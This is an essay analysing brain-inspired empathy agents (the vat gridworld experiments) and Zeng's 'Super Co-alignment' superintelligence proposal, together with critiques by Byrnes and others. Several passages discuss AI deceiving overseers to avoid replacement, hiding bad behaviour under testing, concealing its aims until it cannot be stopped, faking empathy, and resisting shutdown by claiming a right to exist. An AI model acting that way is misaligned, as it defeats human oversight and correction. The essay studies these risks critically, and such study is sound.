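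To judge what an action does to the world, the agent learns how well it could do under 30 imaginary reward schemes. Each scheme assigns a random number between 0 and 1 to every action in every situation, and none has anything to do with the real task. The agent updates all 30 sets of values from its own moves in the real grid:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← the larger of Qᵢ(s, a) and Rᵢ(s, a) + γ · (best Qᵢ in the next situation)

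Here s is the situation, a is the action, Rᵢ is the random reward in scheme i, and Qᵢ is the value the agent has learned. Setting γ to 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. A value can rise but never fall, so it records the best prospect the agent has found so far.

Random rewards are useful because an action that closes off possibilities tends to lower the agent's prospects under many different schemes. An agent that leaves a vat alone can still smash it later, but an agent that has smashed it cannot put it back together. Tong and colleagues adapted the idea from attainable utility preservation, a 2020 method from AI safety research that owes nothing to the brain. They use it to calculate two quantities, in which ∅ means doing nothing and o is the other person's situation:

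Penalty = average over i of |min(0, Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅))|

Empathy = average over i of (Qᵢ(o, a) − Qᵢ(o, ∅))

The penalty counts only losses in the agent's own prospects. The empathy term counts gains and losses in the other person's, which the agent estimates with its own values. Both then go into the total reward:

Total = (Task − α · Penalty + β · Empathy) ÷ ((α + β) / 2)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two random schemes and that α and β are both 2. If the agent waits, its prospects are 0.80 and 0.60. If it smashes a vat, they are 0.50 and 0.70. Only the loss of 0.30 counts, not the gain of 0.10, so the penalty averages 0.15. If the vat is empty, the empathy term is zero, and smashing it earns (−0.01 − 0.30) ÷ 2 = −0.155. Waiting earns −0.01 ÷ 2 = −0.005, so it is the better choice.

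If a person is in the vat, smashing it raises their prospects from 0.20 to 0.70 under one scheme and from 0.30 to 0.60 under the other. The empathy term is 0.40, and the agent's reward for smashing the vat is (−0.01 − 0.30 + 0.80) ÷ 2 = 0.245, so it gains by doing so. If α were still 2 but β were below 0.75, the agent would get a higher reward at that step by leaving the person inside.

### What the agents did

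Tong and colleagues trained agents with and without each term and measured the share of vats left intact and the share of people rescued, over the last 100 training episodes:

| Layout | Measure | Task reward only | Task and penalty | Task and empathy | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BasicVatGoalEnv | Vats intact | 0.038 | 0.995 | 0.007 | 0.992 |
| CShapeVatGoalEnv | Vats intact | 0.499 | 0.666 | 0.497 | 0.666 |
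| BasicHumanVatGoalEnv | Vats intact | 0.013 | 0.997 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| | People rescued | 0.987 | 0.003 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| SideHumanVatGoalEnv | Vats intact | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| | People rescued | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| CShapeHumanVatGoalEnv | Vats intact | 0.502 | 0.733 | 0.498 | 0.502 |
| | People rescued | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| SmashAndDetourEnv | Vats intact | 0.973 | 1.000 | 0.561 | 0.519 |
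| | People rescued | 0.035 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

The clearest result comes from SideHumanVatGoalEnv, where a rescue requires a detour. An agent with only the task reward never rescued the person, and one with the full reward almost always did. BasicHumanVatGoalEnv is useless as a test of empathy, because the agent with only the task reward also freed the person 98.7 percent of the time. It did so because the person was in a shortcut that the agent smashed through.

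The penalty works well in the simplest layout without people, where it raises the share of intact vats from 0.038 to 0.992. It helps much less in CShapeVatGoalEnv. Tong and colleagues write that the agent takes the longer route there without smashing anything, but their table shows that a third of the vats were broken. The average may combine training runs in which the agent learned the detour with others in which it did not.

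SmashAndDetourEnv was meant to show the empathy term and the penalty working together. In the published path, the agent walks round to a spot where it can free the person without breaking an extra vat. But agents with the full reward left a slightly smaller share of vats intact on average than agents with empathy and no penalty (0.519 compared with 0.561). This difference may be due to chance, but adding the penalty to empathy did not raise the intact share by more than 0.004 in any of the four layouts with a person.

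Tong and colleagues noticed that empathy alone did nearly as well in these layouts. They suggest that sparing unnecessary vats may also be in the other person's interest. This fits their formula, in which the empathy term can fall when an action closes off possibilities for the other person. The penalty makes a clear difference only when nobody else is there, so the experiment offers little evidence of an agent balancing compassion against care for property.

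The agents beat an earlier method, Empathic DQN, in which an agent evaluates another's situation in terms of its own task. Agents using that method rescued people close to their route but did poorly when the rescue needed a detour. All these figures come from layouts in which the agents had trained for up to 10,000 episodes, so they do not show that the behaviour would carry over to a new emergency.

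### What the empathy term measures

The agent can see the whole grid, including every vat and the other person's exact position, which makes rescue easy. It does not have to notice a cry for help, nor does it have to work out what the person believes, as the robot in the false-belief test had to. Tong and colleagues call it theory of mind when the agent applies its own set of values to another position on the map.

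The researchers describe the resulting behaviour as autonomous, and in one respect it is. The agent learned what being trapped does to its own prospects and applied that to another person, without being told that rescuing people is good or that smashing a vat frees someone. This is more flexible than a rule about vats. But the researchers decided that improvements in another's prospects should earn a reward, and how large it should be. If different designers made β negative, the same agent would gain by making other people worse off. The agent's altruism isn't fake just because β was set for it, since evolution presumably set the human equivalent. Still, the agent cares about others because its designers arranged it.

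Results in most layouts hardly changed when the researchers varied the weights α and β together between 1 and 20. At the bottom of the range, however, the penalty became too weak and agents broke empty vats to save steps.

A more serious doubt is that the empathy term the agent tries to increase depends mainly on how many things a person can do, because the imaginary rewards are random. Suppose someone is stuck in one square with six possible actions, each with a random reward between 0 and 1. The best of the six will be worth 6/7 on average, or 0.86. If the person can reach ten squares, the best of 60 actions will be worth 60/61 on average, or 0.98. Freeing someone therefore raises the empathy term regardless of what that person feels or wants.

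Freedom and welfare go together in the vat, but often not elsewhere. A patient may need to stay in bed, and a toddler is safer behind a locked gate, but the formula would favour release in both cases. It would also assign no value to easing pain that does not restrict what a person can do. Tong and colleagues have a good reason to use random rewards, since other people's goals may differ from the agent's. Giving someone more options is a sensible guess when an agent knows nothing about what they want, but it is much closer to respect for freedom than to empathy as most people understand it.

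### Empathy without spiking neurons

Tong and colleagues first ran their method on an ordinary neural network. They then replaced its units with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, kept the rest of the architecture, and trained this spiking version with an adapted form of backpropagation. It also performed well, which they call a natural outcome because the method does not depend on the type of network. The altruism therefore comes from the reward formula, not from the spiking neurons or any other brain-like wiring, and a developer could use that formula in many conventional reinforcement learning systems.

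The 2022 and 2024 models rely more heavily on spikes, because the timing of spikes is what links the sight of distress to the agent's own pain. But ordinary networks can learn a similar link. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, gave two simulated animals an energy level to maintain. Only one of them could reach food, and at each step it could either eat or pass the food to its partner. The researchers compared an agent that could see its partner's energy level with one whose own drive included its partner's need:

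drive = own need + 0.5 × partner's need

Seeing the partner's need had almost no effect by itself, and the agent kept the food. The agent shared when the partner's need was part of its own drive. An agent with both abilities shared most selectively, passing food more often when the partner was low on energy.

In a further experiment the agent could no longer read its partner's energy level directly. It learned how its own expressions corresponded to its energy, then used this to interpret its partner's expressions. On a small grid, pairs survived for about 350 steps when the agent only knew its partner's state, and for over 2,100 when it also shared its partner's need. Yoshida and Man used conventional networks to get the main effect that Zeng's team was after, including learning from one's own experience. Their result supports the team's view that understanding others is not enough to make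 an agent help them. But the weight of 0.5, like β in the vat experiment, came from the designers.

Tong's agent also assumes that what is good for it is good for others. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) tested a related assumption in more demanding games. Each agent learns which events bring it reward and uses those events to judge how well the others are doing. In one game, five agents need apples, but the apples stop growing unless somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns no reward. Selfish learners rarely cleaned, but agents that judged others by their own experience did, and the best version divided both the work and the apples almost equally.

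The researchers then made apples worth twice as much to two of the five agents. The agents still shared the apples fairly evenly, but those two got no more than the others. Agents that could see everyone's true rewards did no better at this. Mohamed and colleagues add that their method cannot handle agents whose rewards come from entirely different events. This is a difficulty for an AI system meant to care about people, since it does not eat, tire or fall ill.

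When the agents could see only part of the map, the version that had shared most equally stopped cooperating because its estimates of how well others would do in future became misleading. One of the other versions kept working. The vat agent also relies on estimates of another's future, and Tong and colleagues tested it only with the whole grid in view. The 2024 model coped better with a limited view, although its most empathic agents cleared fewer snowdrifts when they could see only a three-by-three area (6.8 compared with 8.5).

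Zeng's team has run one small test in the physical world. In the 2024 study, a person bent the arm of one Nao robot while a second robot called out "Stop it!" The researchers fed the second robot the first one's joint signals, so it did not have to recognise the injury by sight.

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their environment is too simple and that their agent does not understand human morality. They suggest using language models next because these have better comprehension. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025), the proposal that extends the case for empathy to superintelligence, still cites both their study and the 2024 one.

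Language models already show some altruism without these mechanisms. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) put several of them into simulated societies with conflicting interests. Some, including OpenAI's o3-mini, acted selfishly by default but became more altruistic when a shared message board exposed them to social norms. Others, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's models, consistently pursued the collective good even when it went against their own interests. Good behaviour in a simulation is weak evidence about behaviour when the stakes are real, whether the simulation involves language models or an agent on a grid of 35 squares.

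## The proposal to align superintelligence through self and empathy, and its critics

Zeng worries most about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly everything. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, a 2025 paper he wrote with 15 co-authors, proposes a way to make it safe. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit human intentions and values, and "superalignment" is OpenAI's word for doing this with systems much smarter than people. The paper presents an argument and a research plan, but no new experiments.

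### Why human feedback would fail

Developers align today's language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Zeng and colleagues argue that this works only while people can judge the answers. For example, someone who cannot follow a superintelligent system's plan for a new power grid can only rate how convincing it sounds.

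Other researchers have looked for ways to extend human supervision. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker model supervises a stronger one. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 this way, GPT-4 kept much of its ability. In debate, AI models argue against each other and a person judges. Zeng and colleagues expect such methods to break down, because a strong model may deceive a weak supervisor without getting caught, and a superintelligence may have no reason to keep accepting supervision. The second worry assumes that the system already has goals that conflict with its training, which is what alignment is supposed to prevent.

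They also complain that the existing methods "rely solely on human feedback and set guidelines", but their own survey contradicts this. One method it describes replaces human feedback with feedback from AI. In another, called an assistance game, the system starts out uncertain about what people want and learns it by cooperating with them. This is close to what Zeng wants from an empathic machine, but it doesn't require the system to have a self.

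Zeng and colleagues also have a philosophical objection, which they borrow terms from the Ming dynasty thinker Wang Yangming to express. They argue that an untrained AI has neither good nor evil, and that training on human data brings in both. Human feedback is then meant to teach the system to know one from the other. They think this cannot succeed, because knowing requires understanding, and understanding requires a self. BrainCog is based on the same argument, which has the same weaknesses here. Their prediction that a system following rules it does not understand will fail in unforeseen situations matters most for safety. It is plausible, but they do not show that a system with a self would fail less often.

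### From parental care to machine morality

Zeng and colleagues turn to evolution for an alternative. Following the philosopher Patricia Churchland, they trace morality to the care that mammals give their young, which gradually extended to mates, kin and larger groups. Anxiety about separation and exclusion drove this behaviour, as did the pleasure of affection, approval and company.

They conclude that a moral machine needs self-awareness, theory of mind and affective empathy. It would develop these in roughly the order of the five-level model of the self, and learn from its own experience what harm its actions can do. They expect moral intuition to grow out of this, followed by moral reasoning and unprompted altruism. This is intrinsic alignment, meaning good behaviour that arises from a system's own self-model and empathy. Zeng describes it in the slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in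 Harmony with AGI* as a move from passive value alignment to active moral AI.

The plan depends on developers starting while AI is still weak enough to control, which Zeng and colleagues compare to teaching a child. A machine that has internalised its own early experience should still feel for people, and for less advanced AI, after it has overtaken them. They quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that the fate of gorillas now depends on humans, and add that people can still shape superintelligence, whereas gorillas never had a chance to shape human behaviour.

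They cite the team's 2024 altruism study and the vat experiment as evidence. Neither followed an agent as it became more capable, so neither can show that early empathy lasts. The evolutionary story also includes aggression toward outsiders. Mammals that care for their young will attack outsiders to protect them, and human loyalty to a group often goes with cruelty to its rivals. A machine with these instincts would be safe only if it saw people as part of its own group.

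### What people would still control

Zeng and colleagues would combine empathy with external oversight, meaning the supervision, correction and fixed limits that people or automated systems impose. A machine might understand why helping matters and still choose badly when two people need help and it can reach only one. In such conflicts, people would set the priorities and make the final decision.

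Much of the daily work would be automatic. Testing software would search for cases where the AI's values differ from people's, and interpretability tools, which examine a system's internal workings, would locate the cause so that it could be corrected. The safeguards would have several levels and change as the AI developed. Because human ethics also changes, an algorithm would track moral progress and try to predict its future course.

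The plan is least clear about human supervision. The argument for intrinsic alignment starts from the premise that people can't supervise a superintelligence, yet the plan still depends on their supervision. Zeng and colleagues try to resolve this with automation, and by having the AI "automatically reconstruct safety boundaries" through its own reasoning. But limits that an AI revises for itself restrain it only if it is already trustworthy.

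### Values for people and machines

Zeng and colleagues see "no reasonable logic" by which AI would keep to conventional human values after reaching general intelligence, since it would be able and willing to improve on a system centred on people. They also expect it to ask for rights, including privacy, dignity and continued existence. In their view, people would therefore have to change their own values to live with it, which is why they use the term "co-alignment".

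Zeng had already drafted principles for such a society with two colleagues, Lu Enmeng and Sun Kang. The 2025 proposal summarises them:

| Who should follow them | Principles |
|---|---|
| People | Respect for life, empathy, respect for AI's privacy, avoiding bias and discrimination, responsibility of creators, adapting the law |
| General AI and superintelligence | Empathy and altruism, ensuring safety, respect for privacy, avoiding bias against people and misunderstanding of them, common morality and ethics, constraint mechanisms, protection of existence |
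| Both | Respect for values, rights and autonomy, respect for different kinds of intelligence, collaboration, mutual trust, promoting symbiosis |

Zeng and colleagues call this a very early design that generations of people and machines should revise together. It does not apply to today's AI, which they think could not help write it. They do not promise that it will work, and they write that the whole effort fails if either side fails.

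### Zeng's public position in 2026

Zeng made the argument to a much larger audience in January 2026, in an interview with *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. He described general AI as a tool and superintelligence as something close to a living being, with its own consciousness. He pointed to research in which language models deceived people to avoid being replaced, and hid bad behaviour when they recognised that they were being tested. He said that repeated rounds of attack, defence and evaluation can deal with near-term problems such as privacy leaks, but that human feedback will probably not work on a superintelligence.

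Zeng would prefer a machine to develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself "rather than merely relying on values and rules imposed from the outside", as translated in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). The word "merely" leaves room for rules, and in the same interview he proposed a strict one, that safety should be like a gene in the model, impossible to delete or disobey. That is hard to reconcile with a morality that the machine develops for itself and later renegotiates with people. He also called for an effective international body to coordinate AI governance, and said it was better to slow down a little than to risk catastrophe.

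Zeng sounded more alarmed in July, in a speech at the World Peace Forum in Beijing that the news site Guancha reported in *Zeng Yi: The Risk of AI Replacing Humans and Causing Human Extinction Has Always Existed* (2026). He said that people have a duty to control AI but have not yet found a way to stop it exploiting human weaknesses. He also said that AI can never be made mathematically safe, however it is built, so people should never let it make their decisions for them. If he is right, this applies equally to an AI with a self and empathy.

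In November, Zeng returned to the story of Sima Guang, the boy who smashed the vat, in a talk at Renmin University. Nobody taught Sima Guang to do it, he said, according to Zhao Yutong (2026) in *Would a Clever AI Smash the Vat Like Sima Guang?* The boy knew from experience that water is dangerous and that a hard object breaks a vat, and he could put himself in another's place. Zeng said that today's AI is a tool, not even an assistant, and that his team lets AI gather experience in an environment instead of training it on data. This contrast is slightly overstated, because the team's vat agent also learned from a reward formula that its designers wrote.

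Zeng warns against ever letting AI decide, and also proposes writing shared values with it. These positions are compatible if the warning applies to today's tools and the proposal to a future superintelligence. But Zeng does not explain how anyone would know that a tool had become a partner, and a mistake in either direction could be serious.

### Empathy and deception

Zeng and colleagues concede that theory of mind can also help a machine deceive, and cite a 2024 study by Thilo Hagendorff in which language models induced false beliefs in other agents. In response, they propose combining firm principles, real-time human oversight and "self-other resonance", in which the machine cares about others' interests as it does about its own.

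A superintelligence could become too capable to oversee, so safety would depend mostly on its empathy. Empathy might well discourage cruelty, but it would less clearly discourage lying, since people often lie to spare each other's feelings. A machine that shares its overseers' distress even has a reason to hide bad news from them. It could also fake empathy, just as a language model can fake obedience, and overseers could not detect this from its behaviour alone.

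Zeng can fairly reply that language models learned to deceive without brain-inspired AI. Other developers' systems could still acquire theory of mind even if he left it out of his own. That is a good reason to add empathy to systems that already have theory of mind, but a much weaker reason to build new systems starting with a sense of self.

### Byrnes and the reward function

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks brain-like methods may be the most plausible route to general AI, but he doesn't think this makes them safe. He discussed these views on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, in the episode *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous* (2025). By "brain-like" he means using the brain's principles of learning and thinking, whether or not the system has spiking neurons.

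In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. The cortex learns almost everything from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply innate drives, such as avoiding pain and eating when hungry. Together these drives act as a reward function, the rule that scores what happens to a learning system. Byrnes traces even compassion and the desire for justice to these drives.

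Programmers of a brain-like AI would have to write a reward function too, and could put anything in it. The wrong one would produce a machine callously indifferent to people, and Byrnes writes that "no one knows" what the right one is. Kindness would not appear by itself. If MuZero, an AI that learns to play games, always received a reward of zero, it would act at random forever and would not "start fighting for justice". He adds that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting.

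Byrnes writes about brain-like AI in general and does not respond to Zeng's proposal, but his argument exposes a gap in it. Zeng and colleagues say that self-awareness and empathy will "naturally give rise to moral reasoning". Yet in their own account of evolution, mammals also needed fear of exclusion and pleasure in affection, which are innate drives in Byrnes's sense. The proposal does not say which drives a superintelligence should have or how strong they should be. In the grid experiments, the team had to choose such weights by hand.

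Byrnes's own suggestion is close to Zeng's. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, which he revised in January 2026, he distinguishes "controlled" AI, whose goals the designers choose directly, from "social-instinct" AI. For social-instinct AI, researchers would work out which innate drives make people kind and build those into the AI, leaving out others such as rage and the lust for power. He recommends pursuing both paths but is somewhat more hopeful about social instincts, because people show that they can work.

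Byrnes disagrees that a good upbringing would be enough. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving families, sometimes with gruesome results, because the animals lacked human instincts. An AI that keeps learning after its "childhood" will also meet the real world, and may settle into whatever behaviour suits its drives there. Byrnes partly agrees with Zeng about timing, because an AI's first experiences could matter a great deal if it rewrites itself or does something irreversible while its early wishes still guide it.

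Human goodness also does not guarantee that a machine with copied instincts will be good. The machine would probably lack a human body and community, researchers would copy the instincts imperfectly, and it might have ten times as many neurons as a person. Byrnes sees no clear link between intelligence and kindness even among people. Developers would therefore need to understand exactly how instincts and experience combine, and nobody yet does.

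Testing would not settle the matter either. Today, if an agent misbehaves, its programmers switch it off, change the reward and try again. A sufficiently capable planner would expect this and could hide its aims until the programmers could no longer stop it. Good results from weak agents would then be little evidence about strong ones, a serious problem for a plan to reach superintelligence by starting with children's lessons. Byrnes also doubts that interpretability could solve this problem, because a brain-like system might have millions of learned concepts and would change them as it ran.

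Some researchers question whether safe motives need to resemble human ones. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that they only have to produce safe behaviour whenever an AI has a real chance to act dangerously. On that view, a reliable refusal to deceive would work as well as empathy, even if the motive behind it were alien to humans. The essay admits that this leaves some familiar problems, including AI that pretends to be aligned.

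### Whether a self would make AI harder to control

Critics can use Zeng's own description of superintelligence against his proposal. He said in *People's Daily* that it would develop its own consciousness and that people would struggle to understand or control it, yet he plans to cultivate a self in it deliberately. A machine that values its own existence has a reason to resist being switched off. The principles for symbiosis include both "existence protection" and "constraint mechanisms" but set no priority between them.

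Zeng answers that superintelligence may become self-aware anyway, and that if it does, it should be kind. Byrnes gives this some support, as he expects brain-like AI to be conscious even if its makers try to prevent it. But the answer is hard to reconcile with Zeng's other claim, that a machine cannot think unless its builders give it a self. If that is true, builders could avoid the danger by not giving it one. If a machine can become dangerously capable without a self, then a self is not the foundation of intelligence, as Zeng believes it is. He could still say that somebody will eventually build a machine with a self, but that is a prediction about people, and it also supports the slower pace he recommends.

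Several Chinese writers would rather machines did not have selves, or doubt that morality can start with a machine self. Yang Jianlei, writing in June 2026 in *Hongqi Wengao*, a Party theory journal, argues that people want a technology that extends human abilities, not a second kind of mind, and that AI has no consciousness, value judgement or moral responsibility. The claim about what AI lacks describes present systems well enough, but it does not show that future ones must be the same.

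Tang Shiqi, who heads Peking University's School of International Studies, is more cautious. In an August 2026 essay in *Qunzhong*, he says that morality and emotion arise between people and that AI cannot supply them. But he leaves open whether this will always be true, because a machine might also have feelings if they are chemical and neural processes. He argues that AI mirrors human thought, so a world of deception and war will shape how it treats people. Zeng and colleagues say much the same about how people treat nature and AI. Tang, though, thinks the first task is to improve relations among people, which a self-model cannot do.

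Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University, questions the comparison with childhood. In *Zhongguo Shehui Kexue* in 2025, he argued that the path from narrow AI to superintelligence has breaks, including the change from a tool to an agent. Early lessons might not survive such a change. A child grows into an adult with the same body and a continuous memory, whereas engineers may build a superintelligence on a new design that inherits little from its predecessors.

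### Who decides in a conflict

Suppose engineers want to shut down a superintelligence for repairs and it objects that it has a right to exist. *Super Co-alignment* gives people the final say in its rules for external oversight, but its shared principles require both sides to respect each other's rights and autonomy. Zeng and colleagues also want superintelligence to discard human "biases and selfishness", and it might decide that the wish to shut it down is an example of these.

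They do not give a procedure for settling such a dispute or say who would speak for humanity. A written procedure might not help much, since by assumption people could not force a superintelligence to follow it. The outcome would depend on its goodwill, and therefore on whether intrinsic alignment had worked.

There is a good case for letting values change. Past societies accepted slavery, and a machine that permanently enforced their morality would have been a disaster. But people can take an AI's advice on revising their values and still make the decision themselves. Zeng and colleagues need a further argument for sharing that decision with the AI. Their main one is that a superintelligence would not accept less. That may be realistic, and it is a reason to bargain with such a machine, but it does not show that the machine's values would be better.

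### State control

Hannas and colleagues, discussing Zhu Songchun's work, suspect that value-driven AI suits a censoring government. That suspicion is hard to apply to Zeng's proposal. A state that wants obedient AI has little use for a machine that forms its own moral intuitions, claims privacy and might object to an order. Yang Jianlei's view of AI as an extension of human abilities and "social will" would suit such a state better.

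Zeng has ties to the Chinese state, however. A Beijing municipal science programme funded the 2025 proposal, and he endorsed China's Global AI Governance Initiative in *People's Daily*. The external part of his plan, in which automated systems would detect and correct unwanted values, is the most open to political use, because the authorities could define "common morality and ethics" however they chose. Human feedback is open to the same use in any country, because whoever writes the raters' instructions decides which answers count as good.
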